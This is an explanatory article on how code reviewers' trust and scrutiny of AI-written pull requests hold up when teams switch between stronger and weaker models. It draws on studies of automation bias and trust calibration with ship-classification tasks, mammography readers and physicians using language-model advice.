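# Human review when teams switch between stronger and weaker AI models

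## Why a change of model changes the reviewer's task

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI model has produced before anyone uses it. In software teams, this usually happens on a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer submits for review before the team merges it. Large language models now write many of these changes, and the same people review them whichever model wrote them. This matters because models make mistakes at different rates and teams often switch between them, sometimes without meaning to. It is an open question whether reviewers check more carefully when the model gets worse or keep reviewing in the way that suited the better one.

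### Model tiers and how teams move between them

A tier is a level of model capability, usually tied to price, within one provider's range or across providers. Anthropic has four Claude models on general sale (from weakest to strongest, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2). Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and that Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Meta's Muse Wonder also costs half as much as Fable, so a team can move to a cheaper model by changing provider. Each Claude model has an effort setting, which governs how long it thinks, how many tools it calls and how much it checks its own work. A downgrade is a move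 to a weaker model or setting, whether or not the user chose it.

Teams change tier most deliberately when the reason is cost. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, recommends starting most work on Opus 5.5 at medium effort. From there a team can move down to Sonnet, at half the token price, for a bug fix or a feature with a clear specification, or to Haiku for simple high-volume jobs such as sorting and extraction. It can move up to Fable for major migrations and long unattended runs. A developer who follows this advice may change tier several times a day, and some companies have made using cheaper models part of their budget policy.

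Usage limits and outages force developers to switch models. Vonk (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that, at the November launch, Fable could use up to half of the weekly limit on Anthropic's Pro and standard Team subscriptions. A developer who uses up that share by Wednesday finishes the week on Opus, with the same project and reviewer. An outage can have the same effect with less warning.

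Teams also switch models through routing, where a rule or software chooses the model for each task, often to save money. Osmani suggests Haiku or Sonnet for subagents, the helper models that a main model sends to search files or read logs. Franzen describes the reverse, where a cheaper model does the job and consults Fable when it gets stuck. Either way, one pull request can contain work from two or three tiers of model, and the code doesn't show which tier produced which part.

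Finally, a provider may restrict what its best model will do or who may use it. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and a request that triggers such safeguards may go to another model through a fallback, an automatic switch used when the requested model is unavailable or not permitted for the request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about tests of the earlier Fable 5, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable refused, but its standing dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A reviewer's impression of Fable could likewise be based on the work of two models. A provider may also suspend access entirely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude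 Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind.

These routes differ in what the reviewer knows. A developer who switches down to Sonnet to save money knows about the change, but the colleague who reviews the pull request may not, unless somebody mentions it or the code has a provenance label, an attached record of which model and settings produced it. With routing or a fallback, the developer may not know either.

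### How large the gap can be

The Remote Labor Index shows a wide gap between stronger and weaker models. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent, a model that works through a task with tools and little supervision, attempts each project from start to finish, and evaluators judge the result against what a client would expect from a paid professional. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 about 21%. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%.

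So switching to the next cheaper model halves the share of projects that meet the standard. The ratio was about the same in the summer, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

The share of work that falls short matters most to a reviewer, because failures add to the reviewer's load. That share rises from about 59% to about 79%, an increase of roughly a third, as the success rate falls by about half. These percentages are not error rates for everyday code, since the projects are whole commissions, much bigger than a typical pull request.

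The two tiers score much closer together on coding tests. FrontierCode 2.0 checks whether the maintainers of open-source projects would merge a model's changes. Vonk reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting and 45.3% at the lower "High" setting, while the best Opus 5.5 result was 45.5%. The nearly equal scores of 45.3% and 45.5% cost an average of $6.72 a task with Fable and $12.82 with Opus at maximum effort, according to Franzen, so Opus was more expensive to run despite its lower token price. A reviewer who judged these models by price tier alone would be misled, because the effort setting matters about as much as the model.

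Users' impressions also vary with the task. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who uses both models, finds Fable not appreciably better than Opus for most purposes (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). He prefers Opus for editing and reserves Fable for difficult, complex or long work. If he is right, a team that switches from Fable to Opus needs to do hardly any extra checking on a small fix but a good deal more on a large migration.

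Rankings also go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the new Opus performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and scored slightly higher on the Remote Labor Index, at about 21% against 17.9%. People who formed their view of "Opus" in the spring therefore have a different model in mind from those who formed it in October.

### What reviewers believe and what they do

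Trust is a person's belief about how likely the AI is to be right. Reliance is accepting the AI's output or advice. The two often differ, though people often use the words interchangeably. A reviewer facing a release deadline may approve a change despite doubting it. Another may think a change is almost certainly fine but still run every test by hand because the code handles payments. So a survey that finds reviewers trust a cheaper model less doesn't show whether they treat its work differently.

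Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer puts into checking an output. It shows in the time spent, the depth of the checks (from skimming the changed lines to running the program and trying to break it) and the share of errors found. These can diverge, since a tired reviewer can spend forty minutes on a change and find none of its errors.

Calibration is the match between trust or reliance and the AI's actual reliability. Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that 95 of every 100 AI changes are right, and the team then switches to a model that gets 80 right. The reviewer is as careful as before, but the unchanged belief is now fifteen points too high. Carry-over is keeping the trust or scrutiny formed on one model after a switch to another.

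A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or miss problems it failed to flag, because the aid is usually right. In code review, a reviewer might approve a faulty change because the model's summary describes it as safe, or overlook a security hole because an automated checker raised no warning. Automation bias can occur even when the model never changes, but a downgrade makes it more harmful because the model is wrong more often and reviewers still defer to it as much as before.

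### Counting the errors that get through

An escaped defect is an error in AI output that passes review. The expected number is a product of three terms:

escaped defects = number of outputs × share defective × share of defects the reviewer misses

A change of model affects the second term, while the reviewer controls only the third. In an example with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, a strong model gets 5 out of 100 changes wrong and a weak model gets 20 wrong. Light review catches 40% of the defects and close review catches 80%.

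| Model and review (invented figures) | Defective changes | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, light review | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Strong model, close review | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Weak model, light review | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Weak model, close review | 20 | 16 | 4 |

If a team downgrades to a weaker model and keeps reviewing lightly, its escaped defects rise from 3 to 12. Close review would reduce them to 4, which is still more than before. To get back to 3, reviewers would have to catch 85% of the weaker model's errors. In general, when the defective share quadruples, the missed share has to fall to a quarter of what it was to keep escaped defects constant, here from 60% to 15%. Reviewers who already work carefully may not be able to improve that much, in which case the weaker model leads to more escaped defects even when everyone adjusts.

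The last two terms of the formula may also depend on each other. A weaker model's mistakes could be cruder and easier to see, in which case reviewers would catch a larger share of them after a downgrade without extra effort. Osmani recommends small models for searching and summarising partly because wrong answers there are easy to spot. But the share caught could also fall if a weaker model writes equally polished code based on a worse idea.

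### Two expectations and the opposite error

Reviewers may carry over the trust they built up during a long run of acceptable work, because the new model's changes arrive in the same tool and format, and often in much the same style. The drop in quality can also be hard to notice. In the invented example, a light reviewer finds a defect in 2% of the strong model's changes and in 8% of the weak model's. If defects fall at random, that reviewer has a 43% chance of finding nothing in the weak model's first ten changes, compared with about 17% under close review. Light review therefore makes reviewers less likely to see evidence that they should review more closely.

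The other expectation is that reviewers notice the switch and adjust. Many know about it because they asked for it or heard a colleague complain about the limit. They are professionals who will have to repair whatever breaks, and they will eventually notice if a model fails four times as often. This depends largely on ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards whether an output was correct. A failed build provides that feedback within minutes, but a subtle fault in a billing calculation might take months to surface, and by then nobody remembers which model wrote it.

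Keeping the same level of scrutiny after a downgrade isn't always a mistake, either. If a team follows Osmani's advice and gives Sonnet only well-specified fixes, Sonnet's changes could be no more defective than those Opus produced on harder jobs.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious of a good model after working with a poor one. In one of Anthropic's own tests, which asked for shorter load times across every page of a web app, Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also altered the app's behaviour, while Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40. A reviewer who had learned from the older model to look for altered behaviour would usually find none in the newer model's work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that light review takes 5 minutes and close review takes 20. Reading 100 changes closely then takes 25 extra hours. In that time the reviewer catches 8 more defects from the weak model,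 at about three hours each, but only 2 more from the strong model, at twelve and a half hours each. Close review of the strong model's work may still be worthwhile for a payment system, but it probably isn't for an internal dashboard, where it also leaves the reviewer with less attention for the code that needs it.

### What an ideal test would measure

To settle the question, an experiment would need to study working reviewers on their own codebase and give them time to form a view of one model before replacing it. The researchers would randomly assign who gets a switch, when, in which direction, and whether they are told. A group with no switch would show how much reviewers' attention changes over a few weeks anyway. The tasks would have to be equally hard before and after the switch. The researchers would also plant some identical defects in both models' changes, because a weaker model's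 more obvious mistakes could otherwise make its reviewers look more careful than they were.

The researchers would need to measure trust, reliance and scrutiny separately. They would measure trust by asking reviewers to estimate the probability that each change is correct, reliance by the reviewers' approvals, and scrutiny by time spent, checks run and planted defects found. They would then follow the merged code for some months to count the defects that reviewers missed.

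The available evidence only approximates this design. Laboratory experiments can set an aid's reliability exactly and change it at a chosen time, but their tasks are much simpler than reading code. Medical studies observe trained professionals using a different kind of aid. Events at AI providers and companies involve real changes of model but usually have no comparison group. Records of pull requests show real reviewers doing their usual work, but nobody assigned the models at random, and nobody knows how many defects the code contained.

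## Vessel-classification experiments: how people track an aid whose reliability changes

Three experiments with students at the University of Western Australia recreated a downgrade in a simple form. The students classified ships using an automated aid whose accuracy changed without warning. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported two of them, and a companion paper from the same year reported the other. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed all three experiments to find out how people update their view of an aid from one decision to the next.

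### The task and the schedules

The students saw a map of the sea with ships marked as white circles. For each ship, they applied a set of rules to choose one of six types, such as cargo vessel, and rated their confidence. The aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. Afterwards they saw the correct answer next to their own and the aid's, and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The researchers could therefore measure both trust (the estimated probability) and reliance (whether the student took the advice) for each ship.

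The researchers excluded 20 of the 260 students who didn't seem to engage with the probability question, for example by leaving the slider at its default of 50% more than half the time. The remaining 240 each worked through one of eight schedules.

| Experiment | Condition | Accuracy of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 decisions) | High | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 decisions, then 75% |
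| 2 (160 decisions) | Start-high | 95% and 55%, alternating every 40 decisions |
| 2 | Start-low | 55% and 95%, alternating every 40 decisions |
| 2 | Constant | 75% throughout |
| 3 (160 decisions) | Large drop | 90% for 40 decisions, 30% for 40, then 90% again |
| 3 | Medium drop | The same, with a drop to 50% |
| 3 | Small drop | The same, with a drop to 70% |

The start-high condition resembles the situation of a team that switches back and forth between a strong and a weak model. Experiment 3 is more like an outage or a used-up weekly limit, where the team works with a weaker model for a while and then gets the better one back.

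### How closely the students followed the aid

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but never fully caught up with it. The estimates depended heavily on the most recent result, dropping after the aid made a mistake and rising after it was right. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that students who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates later, when the aid was reliable again. Earlier experience can therefore affect estimates after an upgrade as well as after a downgrade.

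Some of the shortfall may come from the response slider, which reset to 50% each time and could have pulled answers towards the middle. Strickland and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for distorted answers and reached much the same conclusions about how people learn.

The averages hide large differences between students. Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models of learning to each student's estimates, and one model was clearly the best for 83% of them. Among these students, a model with no learning fit best for 47% in the small-drop condition, 26% in the medium-drop condition and 4% in the large-drop condition. (The paper's text gives a range of 7 to 47% across all eight conditions, but its table shows the 4%.) The groups were small. The rounded percentages imply that the 47% was about 9 of 19 students and the 4% was 1 of 23.

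Strickland and colleagues note that some of the non-learners may not have been trying. Others may have adjusted so slightly that the simplest model described them best, since the comparison penalises a model for each extra parameter. In either case, their estimates hardly changed when the aid's error rate rose from 10% to 30%. This matters for model tiers because moving down a tier may often reduce accuracy only slightly. In the invented code review example above, accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, a smaller change than these students experienced.

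### The delta rule

The simplest learning model that did well is the delta rule, which changes a belief in proportion to how wrong it just turned out to be:

new belief = old belief + a × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each outcome changes the belief. At 0 the belief never changes, and at 1 it equals the last outcome.

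Suppose someone believes that an aid is right 90% of the time and updates that belief with a learning rate of 0.05. If the aid gets the next answer right, the belief rises to 0.90 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.905. If the aid gets it wrong, the belief falls to 0.90 + 0.05 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.855. The error moves the belief nine times as far as the success because it was further from what the person expected. As long as the aid is right 90% of the time, there are on average nine successes for every error, so the belief stays around 90%.

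Under this rule, older results count for less and less, so even after a long run of good work, a person's estimate of the aid's accuracy soon falls if the aid gets worse. Somebody who gave every past result equal weight would still estimate about 89% accuracy after 1,000 decisions at 90% and 40 more at 60%. Strickland and colleagues tested a model of this kind, and it best described at most 9% of the clearly classified students in any condition. If reviewers learn the way most of these students did, a year with a strong model shouldn't make them much slower to adjust than a couple of months would.

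### A worked downgrade from 90% to 60%

The delta rule gives a rough idea of how long adjustment takes. In this illustration, a reviewer correctly believes that a model gets 90% of its changes right. The team then switches to a model that gets 60% right, and nobody tells the reviewer. With an assumed learning rate of 0.05, each outcome closes 5% of the remaining gap on average:

average belief after n outcomes = 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.95ⁿ

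| Outcomes the reviewer has seen | Average belief | Changes reviewed, if the reviewer learns one outcome in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 78% | 50 |
| 20 | 71% | 100 |
| 40 | 64% | 200 |

After ten outcomes, the reviewer's estimate of the model's accuracy is still 18 points too high. The last column is for a reviewer who finds out whether a change was correct only one time in five, perhaps because few changes are tested thoroughly, and who therefore needs five times as many changes to learn the same amount. After 40 changes, this reviewer has seen only eight outcomes and still believes the model is right about 80% of the time, whereas someone who saw all 40 would estimate 64%.

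These results depend heavily on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the belief is still at 80% after 40 outcomes, but with a rate of 0.35 it falls to 63% after five. Both rates are within the range Strickland and colleagues estimated from the students, because the best-fitting model combines a slow rate and a fast rate.

### Two learning speeds

No single learning rate could explain both the gradual drift in the students' estimates and their sharp reactions to the latest result. A rate low enough to match the drift understated the reactions, while a higher rate fit the reactions but got the long-run learning wrong.

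In the two-speed version, which Strickland and colleagues call a two-kernel delta rule, the person keeps two running beliefs. Both start at the same point and follow the same formula, but one has a low learning rate and the other a high one. The person normally answers with the slow belief. A gap between the beliefs that exceeds some threshold suggests that the aid has changed, so the person answers with the fast belief until the gap closes. This model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions and second best in the start-low condition, where the result depended on one student with unusual answers.

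The average estimates for the start-high condition were a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 percentage points. The table applies them to someone who starts with a belief of 90% and then sees two errors followed by a success.

| Event | Slow belief | Fast belief | Gap in points | Stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Error | 87% | 59% | 29 | 87% |
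| Error | 85% | 38% | 47 | 38% |
| Success | 85% | 60% | 25 | 85% |

One error barely changes people's stated belief in the aid's reliability, but a second error in a row lowers it sharply, and a single success restores it. If errors fall at random, the chance that two given answers in a row are both wrong is 1% for an aid that is 90% accurate and 16% for one that is 60% accurate. Someone who learns like this would lose confidence much more often after a downgrade, but would keep recovering it too quickly. A reviewer might check the next change or two closely and then relax, even though the model was still as unreliable. This prediction about reviewers is a guess, because the experiments recorded beliefs and acceptance of advice but not how hard people checked.

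Other students kept the same estimate of the aid's reliability until the evidence against it became strong enough, then jumped to a new one. This pattern best described 37% of the clearly classified students in the start-high condition, the same share as the two-speed rule. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts who have used an aid for a long time may come to learn this way, because they have little reason to revisit their opinion until something goes noticeably wrong. An experienced reviewer might then miss a moderate drop in quality.

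### Why missed errors mislead

The students always found out when the aid was wrong, but code reviewers often know only about the errors they catch, which distorts what they learn.

Suppose that a share e of the model's outputs is wrong, that the reviewer notices a share d of those errors, and that the reviewer takes everything else to be correct. The reviewer then records a failure for a share e × d of the outputs and a success for all the others, so the average recorded outcome is 1 − e × d. Under the delta rule, a belief stops moving on average when it equals the average recorded outcome:

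settled belief = 1 − e × d

If a model gets 40% of its changes wrong and a reviewer notices half of the errors, the reviewer's estimate of its accuracy settles at 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, although the model is right only 60% of the time. More experience doesn't help, because each new change brings the estimate closer to 80%. The learning rate affects only how quickly it gets there.

A downgrade also looks smaller than it is. If the previous model got 10% of its changes wrong, the same reviewer believed it was right 95% of the time. Accuracy has fallen by 30 points, from 90% to 60%, but the reviewer's estimate falls by only 15, from 95% to 80%. Repeated errors also give less warning, because the reviewer has a 4% chance of noticing errors in both of a given pair of consecutive changes, compared with 16% for someone who sees every error.

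The settled belief is too high by e × (1 − d), which is also the share of outputs that become escaped defects. In the example, both are 20%, and the reviewer cannot determine either from the review alone. The overestimate grows if trust makes the reviewer check less. If the share of errors noticed drops from a half to a quarter, the settled belief rises to 90%, the correct figure for the old model.

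The calculation assumes that the reviewer never mistakes good code for bad and never hears about missed defects later. False alarms and later bug reports would both lower the belief. The direction of the error fits experiments that remove feedback, such as those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where people relied on an AI less only after they saw it fail.

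### Whether the students accepted the advice

In Experiments 2 and 3, Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept advice when they rated the aid's reliability above their confidence in their own classifications. A lower opinion of the aid therefore didn't necessarily mean less use of it. An aid rated at 70% is still worth following for someone who expects to be right half the time, but not for someone who expects to be right 90% of the time. If the same holds for code, switching to a weaker model would change behaviour least among reviewers working in an unfamiliar part of the codebase, who doubt their own judgement most.

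Low reliability also made the students' estimates diverge from their acceptance of advice, so their stated trust was a poorer guide to their behaviour after the aid had performed badly. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier experiments with the same kind of mismatch, which is why the study measured only behaviour.

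*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs about AI, separates three problems that can all look like a failure to adjust. Feedback may leave people's stated beliefs unchanged, change them too little, or change them properly without changing how much people rely on the AI. Each problem needs a different remedy. A reviewer who hasn't noticed that the model is worse needs better information about its errors. One who has noticed but still approves its changes at the same rate might benefit more from a rule about what to do when confidence is low.

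### Rising and falling reliability

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues at Dalhousie University in Canada studied slower changes, in both directions, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Participants judged whether a briefly shown pattern of squares, split 51 to 49, contained more blue or more orange. An aid gave a recommendation on each of 300 trials. For 45 people its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points, and for 53 others it rose from 50% to 100%. Every ten trials, participants rated how far they agreed that they could trust the aid. They knew that its accuracy might vary but never learned whether an answer was right.

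In the falling group, trust started high and declined after a delay. In the rising group, trust also declined, and it didn't recover even in the final block, when the aid was always right. Another 49 people started with a 70% accurate aid, and their trust grew as the aid improved. A very poor start may therefore be harder to overcome than a mediocre one, although the researchers recruited these 49 people separately and compared them with the earlier group.

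Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, an account of the study from the same laboratory, offers a possible reason. People who decided early that the aid was useless may have stopped checking its recommendations against the picture. Without feedback, they had no other way to learn that it had improved. A reviewer who rejects a weak model's changes after a quick look could miss an upgrade in the same way.

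*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) tested whether missing feedback fully explained the problem. Its 80 participants, recruited online, did the same kind of task with an aid whose accuracy varied over the same range, but they saw the correct answer after every trial. Their trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy, whether it rose or fell. The group that started with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than a coin toss. That group's own accuracy fell along with the aid's, which suggests that they kept using its advice.

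This is hard to reconcile with the vessel experiments, where people also got feedback every time and did adjust. Part of the difference may be due to the questions asked. The vessel students estimated the chance that the next answer would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system", which can cover more than accuracy. The vessel students also answered after every decision instead of every tenth one, and most of the changes they faced were sudden and larger than ten points. If gradual change is harder to notice, reviewers could react less when a team shifts its work to cheaper models over several months than when it switches overnight.

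Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people give their own answer before they saw the aid's, and counted how often they switched when the two disagreed. Stated trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid got worse. The tendency to switch rose by about two percentage points a block in the first group and fell by about three in the second, while the aid's accuracy changed by ten points a block. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. The participants had no feedback here either, so they may have been reacting to how often the aid contradicted an answer they felt sure about.

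Early impressions also matter in tasks closer to office work. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, includes experiments on legal decisions and on delivery planning, the latter in four sessions over two weeks. Some initial experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time after its performance changed. People also became more tolerant of its errors as they got used to it.

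### Steady and varying reliability

The studies so far measured what people thought of an aid or whether they took its advice. Experiments from the early 1990s tested whether people caught an aid's failures, which is a closer measure of scrutiny. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges for faults. They also had to catch any fault that the automation missed.

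Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the automation always caught 14 (87.5%), for others it always caught 9 (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between the two levels from block to block. The groups did about equally well in the first block. After that, people with the alternating system caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed in every block, and from the fifth block on they caught over 80%. Detection stayed low among people whose automation never changed. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, these people improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

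People with the steady but poor automation were no better at catching missed faults than people with the steady and good one. If scrutiny depended only on beliefs about reliability, users of the poor system should have been more watchful, because it left them seven faults to find in each block instead of two. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that people may settle into a routine with an unreliable aid almost as easily as with a reliable one. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted something like this, based on the idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that this attitude strengthens if the device always behaves the same way.

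This suggests that reviewers may stay more alert when a team alternates between model tiers several times a day than when it moves to a cheaper model and stays there. In the second case, attention could fade once the new error rate feels normal. Nobody has tested this with AI-written code.

Workload also mattered. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, participants were again substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. A developer who sets aside an hour for review is closer to this single-task condition than one who approves changes between meetings.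 The gauge task is also more like working with an automated bug checker than reviewing code written by a model, because participants had to find what the automation had failed to report.

### How far this applies to code reviewers

The students in the vessel experiments saw the right answer after every decision, which is nearly ideal for tracking an aid, and they still lagged behind changes in its reliability. Reviewers who get slower and less complete feedback would probably lag more if they had only their own experience to learn from. The students also had to estimate the aid's reliability after every decision, which must have kept it on their minds, while reviewers rarely have to estimate how often a model is right.

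Unlike the students, however, reviewers often know that the model has changed. The closest thing to an announcement in these studies was the instruction in Experiment 3 that the aid had been 90% reliable. Strickland and colleagues estimated that students' average starting beliefs about the aid's reliability were between 77% and 84% in that experiment, compared with 58% to 78% in the experiments that gave no figure. Being told the figure seems to have raised students' starting beliefs, though not all the way to 90%. An announced downgrade might likewise lower reviewers' trust part of the way at once, with the rest of the adjustment coming from experience.

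The aid's mistakes in these experiments were also unrelated to the ship's features, so there was no pattern to learn. Code reviewers can learn, for example, that a model is good at tests but unreliable with database changes, and focus their attention accordingly. After a switch, that knowledge could be out of date even if the new model makes the same number of mistakes overall, and a single reliability figure wouldn't show the change.

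Finally, the students classified each ship themselves before seeing the aid's recommendation, so they always had their own answer to compare it with. Code reviewers usually start from the model's finished work and have to decide how much effort to put into checking it. The students had no such choice, because they saw the correct answer a moment later no matter how carefully they had looked.

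## Medical readers whose AI aid gives wrong advice or is taken away

The students who classified ships had no professional experience of the task and little at stake. Doctors who read scans have years of training, and their mistakes can be fatal, so studying them is a better test of whether expertise stops people from trusting an aid too much. These studies also help to separate three problems that would look alike in a count of escaped defects. A doctor may follow wrong advice, look less carefully because the aid is there, or lose the skill to check without it.

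### Wrong suggestions after a run of right ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

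| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also rejected some good suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer in 70% of the 40 later cases. At these rates, the inexperienced group would get about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%, so even the very experienced group's checking barely improved accuracy.

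According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), reading times fell as the experiment went on. The radiologists may have been getting used to the software, but they would probably have slowed down if they had become suspicious of its suggestions.

This looks like carry-over, although the experiment can't prove it. No group saw bad suggestions first, so the radiologists might have followed the wrong ones as often without seeing ten good ones beforehand. Every image also came with a suggestion, so part of the gap in the table could come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment's results may not apply directly to a product in daily use.

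A smaller study found that experience can fully protect readers from wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms, bulges in an artery, that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experts may find it easier to judge whether a marked spot is an aneurysm than to resist a suggested category, because the mark shows exactly what to check.

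Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested whether wrong AI advice misleads radiologists less often when they form their own opinion first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and that the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. When radiologists saw the advice first, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the mammogram first, they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The team suggests an initial unaided reading as a safeguard, but these figures hardly support that.

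Heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the AI, roughly halved both rates. But they came in the last round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often than the least experienced (30.0% versus 41.7%), but each group had only two people.

### Physicians trained to question a language model

A 2025 randomised trial used advice written by a language model, which is closer to what code reviewers see. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

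The doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

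All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically, so they knew that such models make mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's public registration, describes a single-blind design and mentions no warning about planted errors. The doctors were much like a reviewer who knows that AI-written code can be wrong but doesn't know that today's changes come from a weaker model. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it, but the course wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

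### Reported trust and actual reliance

Readers who notice an aid's errors and trust it less may still keep relying on it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of people using AI for risky decisions or considering it. They conclude that a drop in reported trust doesn't reliably produce a matching drop in reliance.

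The evidence for this is thin. Only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly, their reliance fell less, and they still relied on the AI too much. Another study raised the stakes without changing the AI's accuracy, which also affected stated trust more than behaviour. Fike and colleagues didn't aim to cover all the research, but their conclusion fits the mismatch between trust and behaviour among the ship-classifying students.

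### Looking less when the aid finds nothing

When an AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has no AI finding to question. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same images six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. An eye tracker recorded where they looked both times.

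The set included 14cancers that the AI had failed to detect. Readers found a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

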